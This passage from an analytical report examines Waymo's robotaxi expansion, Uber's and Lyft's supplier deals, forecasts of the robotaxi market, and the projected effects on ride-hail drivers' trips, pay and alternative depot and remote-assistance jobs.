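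The advantage may also be smaller for a large fleet. Waymo has only a few hundred cars in each of Austin and Atlanta, so Uber can give them the trips that suit them best. A fleet ten times as large would have to take less convenient trips or wait longer between passengers. When customers book directly, Waymo also learns who they are and can build their loyalty before another robotaxi company arrives.

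Waymo has the better evidence that it can sell rides itself, since it already does so at scale in several large cities. Uber's case for selling rides through its app is stronger for a new robotaxi company with few cars and no customers. Waymo's contract with Lyft in Nashville suggests that Waymo still values help with cleaning and charging, which it can buy without giving up its own app.

### Uber's other robotaxi suppliers

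Uber is signing up other suppliers so that it doesn't depend on Waymo. In August 2026 it had robotaxis in seven cities and expected to have them in 15 by the end of the year. Its count appears to include cities where the cars still carry a human operator. Khosrowshahi listed the following plans:

| Supplier | Cities | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| Nuro (software) and Lucid (cars) | San Francisco Bay Area | By the end of 2026 |
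| Zoox | Las Vegas | By the end of 2026 |
| Wayve | London and Tokyo | By the end of 2026 |
| Baidu | London | By the end of 2026 |
| Pony and Verne | Zagreb | By the end of 2026 |
| Nvidia | Los Angeles and San Francisco | 2027 |
| Rivian | Possibly San Francisco and Miami | 2028 |

Several of these would give Uber robotaxis in cities where Waymo is now only a competitor. But the hedge is small. Szumski reports that Uber expects to have 700 robotaxis on its platform by the end of 2026. Waymo had more than 500 in Austin and Atlanta in September 2026, so if the 700 includes them, all the other suppliers together would provide fewer than 200. ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026) gives a target of more than 2,000 by 2027, about half the size of Waymo's fleet in September.

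Uber's longer-term plans are much larger, with commitments for about 120,000 vehicles over the next few years. At $70,000 to $80,000 each, the range Khosrowshahi gave for the Lucid car, they would cost $8.4 billion to $9.6 billion. Uber's free cash flow in the year to June 2026 was only slightly more, at about $10 billion. But Uber wants outside investors to finance some of the fleet, and other models may be cheaper.

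Szumski thinks that Uber is better off when partners own the cars, but that Waymo's decision to enter cities alone makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance some itself. Uber would then lose part of the advantage that Noh, Tunca and Xu describe, because it too would have money tied up in cars when demand fell. It would also depend on unproven suppliers. An analyst on the August call questioned whether Lucid could deliver its vehicles, and Khosrowshahi pointed to the backing of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which is also a large investor in Uber.

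### Lyft's smaller network

Lyft has less business elsewhere than Uber to make up for losses in Waymo's cities. Its bookings are about a fifth of Uber's ride bookings, it has no comparable food delivery business, and it depends much more on the United States. If Lyft's American business had the same mix of cities as Uber's, the 20 largest American cities would provide about 30% of its American bookings, compared with 12% of Uber's ride bookings worldwide.

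A smaller network is also more sensitive to losing drivers. The distance to the nearest free car falls roughly with the square root of the number of free cars. Uber has about twice as many trips as Lyft in San Francisco. If it also has twice as many free cars, Lyft's waits should be about 40% longer, or 4.5 minutes when Uber's are 3.2. Obi's actual figure for Lyft was 5.1 minutes. If each company then lost a tenth of its free cars, the average wait would grow by about 10 seconds for Uber and 17 seconds for Lyft.

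Lyft has its own deals with other suppliers. In 2025 it began offering May Mobility's robotaxis in Atlanta, with human operators aboard at first, and agreed to bring Baidu's to Europe. The Atlanta cars matter more for its competition with Waymo, because Uber sells Waymo rides there and Lyft earns nothing from them. Lyft could try to offer Waymo's cars in Atlanta after the exclusive agreement ends in 2028, but by then Waymo will have its own app in the city and less reason to share the fare.

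## Projecting the effect of a larger fleet

In early 2026 Waymo expected to pass one million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Quartz. Estimates for autumn 2026 range from about 540,000 to 700,000. Waymo will almost certainly miss the target, because even from the top of that range it would have to add 300,000 weekly rides in December, more than it added in the eleven months to March.

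One reason is that Waymo doesn't have enough cars. Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that it had roughly 4,000 in October. For Waymo to give a million rides a week, each of those cars would have to make almost 36 trips a day, compared with about 20 now.

Waymo plans to use part of the $5 billion it borrowed in autumn 2026 to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Stumpf also cites a reported goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. At 20 rides per car per day, 8,000 cars would give 1.1 million rides a week, which matches the ride target. But Waymo would have to add 4,000 cars in about ten weeks to get there. S&P Global Mobility (2025) put the fleet at roughly 2,500 in November 2025, so Waymo has since added fewer than 140 a month on average. Reaching 20,000 on time would require adding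 more than 1,100 a month.

The table applies the earlier assumptions to each fleet: a displacement ratio of 0.6, 1.5 trips an hour and a 20-hour week.

| Waymo's fleet | Weekly rides | Trips drivers lose each week | Equivalent number of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (October 2026) | 560,000 | 336,000 | 11,000 |
| 8,000 | 1.12 million | 672,000 | 22,000 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 million | 1.68 million | 56,000 |

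As before, fewer people would quit than the last column suggests. The table also assumes that all the cars are in the United States. Waymo is testing in London and Tokyo and has announced plans for Canada, Singapore and Spain, and its cars there would take no work from American drivers.

### Doubling in existing cities or opening in new ones

The same number of added rides can affect drivers very differently depending on where Waymo puts them. In the invented city, Waymo's 150,000 weekly rides have cut drivers' trips from 940,000 to 850,000. Suppose Waymo adds another 150,000 rides.

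In the first case, all of them are in the same city. Waymo gives 300,000 rides there, and drivers lose 180,000 trips. T, the fraction of trips they keep, is 760,000 ÷ 940,000, or 0.809. With an elasticity of 1.2, hourly pay is 0.809^(1/2.2), or about 91%, of what it would have been without Waymo.

In the second case, Waymo adds no rides in that city and divides the new rides equally among five other cities of the same size. Each of the five gets 30,000 Waymo rides, and its human drivers lose 18,000 trips. The last column below is for the full-time driver from the earlier example.

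| | Human trips lost | Hourly pay | Fall in total hours | Full-time driver's weekly income after car costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Waymo | 0% | $24.00 | 0% | $560 |
| Existing city now | 9.6% | $22.92 | 5.4% | $524 |
| Existing city, Waymo rides doubled | 19.1% | $21.79 | 10.9% | $485 |
| Each of five new cities | 1.9% | $23.79 | 1.0% | $553 |

If Waymo doubles its rides in the existing city, a full-time driver there loses another $39 a week. If it spreads the added rides across five cities instead, full-time drivers in those cities lose $7 a week each, which few would notice. In both cases, drivers as a group lose another 90,000 trips a week, worth $1.08 million at $12 per trip.

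These results depend on how quickly drivers leave. If Waymo's rides doubled and the elasticity were 6, hourly pay would be only 3% lower than without Waymo, but total hours would be nearly 17% lower. If Waymo had to cut fares to fill the extra cars and the displacement ratio fell to 0.4, drivers would lose 12.8% of their trips with Waymo's rides doubled, instead of 19.1%.

Waymo is growing both ways: it opened in three new cities in September and expanded within existing markets in late October. Lambert reports that the October expansion extended the Los Angeles service down the coast to Torrance and the San Diego service north to La Jolla, and nearly doubled coverage on the east side of Orlando. For a driver who works in Torrance, this is much like Waymo opening in a new city.

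Waymo may have a financial reason to concentrate its cars. BCG's *Here at Last the Evolution of the Robotaxi* estimates that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles to break even, probably across 10 to 15 cities, or 1,000 to 2,000 per city. The Bay Area already has over 1,200, but Atlanta has just over 200, so its fleet would have to grow about fivefold to reach even the low end of that range. If BCG is right, drivers should expect something closer to the first case, at least in the cities Waymo already serves.

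### Cars, permits, freeways and demand

Waymo probably has suppliers for the cars it wants. Stumpf reports that Hyundai plans to make "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for the company. A second model, the Ojai van made by Geely's Zeekr brand, became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

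Putting the cars into service takes longer, because each city needs charging stations, parking and staff. BCG estimates that opening in a new American city costs $15 million to $30 million and takes up to two years, and that operators then add only 250 to 300 cars there a year. At that rate, Waymo could add about 4,000 cars a year across its 14 cities. The plan for 20,000 would require more than three times that many a year, though BCG expects the pace to improve.

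Permits also limit Waymo, and local opposition can slow it down even where it has state permission. Santa Monica ordered it to stop charging cars overnight at two sites after neighbours complained about the cars' reversing alarms, according to S&P Global Mobility. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor petitioned members of Congress to regulate Waymo's cars after they caused gridlock on 4 July 2026.

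Freeway access determines which trips a larger fleet can take. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August, it was still testing at Love Field airport and had not begun driverless freeway tests, the last step before it offers freeway routes to riders (*From the road*, 2026). Waymo has suspended freeway rides everywhere since November. During the suspension, adding cars will mostly increase competition for short trips, and human drivers will probably keep more of the long ones.

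Demand is harder to judge. In a BCG survey, only 30% to 35% of American and European consumers were willing to use a robotaxi, though BCG expects about 60% of Americans to be willing by around 2030. In Dallas, nearly 150,000 people from Waymo's waiting list had ridden by August. With 100 cars giving 20 rides a day each, Waymo could have provided only about two rides per person in its first five months or so there, so it was probably short of cars. California's filings suggest that it may have been short of riders in its largest market.

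### Why more of Waymo's miles are empty

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18% more than in the second, while rides fell by 3%. Hubbard found that 47.9% of those miles carried no passenger, up from 41.1%. These empty miles include drives to pickups and miles with no ride assigned. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in one quarter.

About 4.3 million of the 5.1 million miles that Waymo added were empty. Its cars drove 3.9 miles without a passenger per ride, up from 2.8 in the previous quarter. The share of miles with a passenger had risen from 45% to about 58% as the service matured, but Waymo lost roughly half of that gain in three months.

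Hubbard suggests three possible reasons. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, leaving more cars to circulate during a weak July and August. Waymo may have sent cars into new territory to prepare for its expansion. Or the freeway pause may have left cars badly placed, with some routes open and others still closed. More than one could be true, and the data can't show how much each contributed.

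If Waymo has more cars than it can fill, adding thousands more will take fewer trips from drivers than the fleet table suggests, unless Waymo cuts its fares. If Waymo was preparing to serve new districts, the empty miles are an early sign of more competition there. Monthly mileage for each district would help show which explanation is right. A surplus of cars should have shrunk in September, when rides rose by 24%, whereas preparation would mean miles driven in places where Waymo had no riders yet.

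Human drivers also drive without passengers, but apparently less than Waymo's cars do. Gridwise's *Autonomous Vehicles Are Transforming Ride-Hailing* reports that empty miles average 20% to 22% of the total in ride-hail, and that robotaxis need to cut their share to 12% to 15% to be profitable at scale. The human figure may leave out some driving that California counts for Waymo, such as trips to and from a depot, so the real gap could be smaller.

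### S&P Global's forecast and newer ones

S&P Global projects that robotaxis will provide about 10% of American ride-hail trips by 2030 and as many as human drivers by around 2041. Quartz and Gridwise reported these projections in early 2026, when Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week. S&P also thinks robotaxis will probably need to charge about $1 a mile to make a profit at scale. Gridwise compares this with about $3.25 for a ride with a driver.

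The $1 is a future price, and Waymo charges far more now. Its average price in San Francisco in January was $19.69, and its rides in California average about four miles, which implies nearly $5 a mile. Short trips cost more per mile, so this overstates the gap with human drivers. A BCG consultant quoted in The Economist's *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race* estimates that operating costs are even higher, at $7 to $9 a mile for robotaxis, compared with $2 to $3 for ordinary ride-hail.

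Empty miles make a price of $1 a mile harder to reach. If 47.9% of miles are empty, a company that charges $1 for each mile with a passenger can spend only 52 cents on each mile it drives and still break even. At Gridwise's 15%, it could spend 85 cents.

Tunay Tunca, one of the economists who modelled competition between platforms and robotaxi companies, thinks platforms will keep their advantage unless robotaxi fares fall to about half of theirs. In WTOP's *How much do Uber and Lyft drivers need to fear robotaxis* (2026), he calls that unlikely within five to ten years. S&P's $1 would be less than a third of $3.25, but Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) puts ride-hail at just over $2 a mile, which would place $1 close to Tunca's threshold.

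Waymo, however, has gained a large share without such low prices. In June 2026 it had about 15% of gross bookings in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, above S&P's national figure for 2030, even though it charged more than Uber in San Francisco. But those shares apply only within the areas it serves. Americans took 3.6 billion ride-hail trips in 2024, or 69 million a week, according to S&P figures reported by Axios. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would be 0.7% of that. If robotaxis had 15% of trips wherever they operated, they would need to operate in places with two thirds of the country's ride-hail trips to reach 10% nationally.

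S&P's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. S&P expects Americans to take 15 billion ride-hail trips in 2040. Steady growth to that level would mean about 6.1 billion trips in 2030. Carrying a tenth of them would take about 84,000 robotaxis, each giving 20 rides a day. Yet S&P Global Mobility's December 2025 forecast puts annual American sales of autonomous vehicles at only 85,000 in 2035. If sales grew steadily to that level from perhaps 2,000 in 2025, fewer than 40,000 would be on the road by the end of 2030.

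Either the 10% will come later or the sales forecast is too low. Waymo's plans suggest the forecast is too low, because the same sales path would put only about 10,000 robotaxis on American roads by the end of 2027, half the number Waymo alone wants. In April, S&P Global Mobility (2026) was still forecasting worldwide sales of about 500,000 for 2035, not much more than the 460,000 it had expected for China and the United States together.

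Other recent forecasts are mostly higher. In April 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the American robotaxi market in 2030 from $7 billion to $19 billion. At $20 a ride, $19 billion would pay for 950 million rides, or about 15% of the 6.1 billion trips above. BCG expects 350,000 American robotaxis by 2035 and thinks they will eventually replace 55% to 85% of taxi and ride-hail trips in wealthy cities. Forecasts of the worldwide fleet in 2035 vary widely. BCG predicts 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis, Morgan Stanley's *Robotaxis Enter the Fast Lane* about 2.5 million, and Goldman Sachs 6 million.

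Drivers could have more work in 2040 than they do now even if robotaxis take half of all trips. In a market of 15 billion trips, drivers would complete 7.5 billion, about twice as many as in 2024. If each robotaxi trip displaces 0.6 driver trips, that would still be 37.5% fewer than the 12 billion they would have had without robotaxis. But if the market did not grow at all, a half share would leave drivers with 1.8 billion trips, half of what they had in 2024.

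The outlook for drivers therefore depends heavily on whether the market quadruples. S&P expects younger people to use ride-hail for daily commutes instead of owning cars. Goldman Sachs is more sceptical, at least for the next decade, because owning and running a car costs only 77 cents to $1 a mile. In *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026), the Eno Center for Transportation expects robotaxis, ride-hail drivers and private cars to coexist because their costs differ. That is a reason to think some drivers will remain, but it doesn't show how many.

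### Depot and remote-assistance jobs

Robotaxis also create work, since someone has to clean, charge and repair them and help them when they get stuck. The best evidence on depot jobs is from Nashville, where Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive looks after Waymo's cars. In *Flexdrive by Lyft’s Next Era of AV Fleet Management Starts in Nashville*, Flexdrive's chief executive, Parks (2026), announced more than 70 full-time positions and a depot able to charge "hundreds" of vehicles. Nashville had just over 100 Waymos in September, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*. That would be about 0.7 jobs per car, falling to 0.23 if the same staff eventually look after 300.

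Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter. With about 2,100 cars in the state, that is around six times per car per week. If each took ten minutes, which is a guess, staff would spend about an hour a week helping each car. But they also have to be available when nothing is wrong. Goldman Sachs estimates that each human supervisor now covers six vehicles and expects that number to reach 26 by 2035. If supervisors were on duty day and night, the current ratio would require 28 hours of work per car per week.

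If each robotaxi ride replaces 0.6 trips by human drivers, a robotaxi that gives 140 rides a week replaces 84 trips. At 1.5 trips an hour, that is 56 hours of driving. The table compares those hours with the work the robotaxi creates, assuming a 40-hour week for depot workers.

| Per robotaxi | Hours of work per week |
|---|---|
| Driving replaced | 56 |
| Depot work, 70 staff for 100 cars | 28 |
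| Depot work, 70 staff for 300 cars | 9 |
| Remote assistance, six cars per supervisor | 28 |
| Remote assistance, 26 cars per supervisor | 6.5 |

With the highest figures, robotaxis create as much work as they replace. This is unlikely to last, because Lyft has presumably hired for a larger fleet than Nashville has now, and supervisors should be able to handle more cars as the software improves. The lower figures add up to about 16 hours, or 28% of the driving replaced. A fleet of 20,000 cars would then create the equivalent of about 7,800 full-time jobs and replace the equivalent of 28,000. Neither total includes engineers or the people who build the cars.

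Empty driving adds to this work. Waymo's cars needed help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, so the number of stops rises with miles driven rather than with rides. Stops per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4.0 as the cars drove more miles without passengers.

Parks reports that half of the people hired so far for the new Nashville depot were current or former Lyft drivers, and drivers who apply get priority for interviews. If that proportion holds for all 70 jobs, about 35 will go to drivers. At 56 hours per car per week, Nashville's first 100 Waymos replace the work of about 280 people driving 20 hours a week.

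Two of those former drivers said they preferred the new work. Chauncy Thompson liked the consistent hours, and Jonathan Baines, who had driven for Lyft for more than ten years, enjoyed the job more, though he missed talking to passengers. Landymore notes that Lyft arranged the interviews. Conditions may be worse elsewhere. Reist interviewed an anonymous contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots who had to clean human faeces out of the cars. Reist accuses Waymo of poor labour practices, but the article is openly hostile to the company and may be no more representative than the Nashville interviews.

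Parks describes the Nashville jobs as stable and skilled but doesn't say what they pay. Even a low wage could be an improvement for some full-time drivers. At California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour, a depot worker would earn $676 before tax for 40 hours and wouldn't have to supply a car. The driver in the example works 45 hours and has $524 left after car costs.

Many drivers could not easily switch to depot work. Nashville Scene points out that driving has long been an entry-level job for immigrants and people without advanced training. Someone who drives ten hours a week around another job or childcare would have little use for a full-time depot shift.
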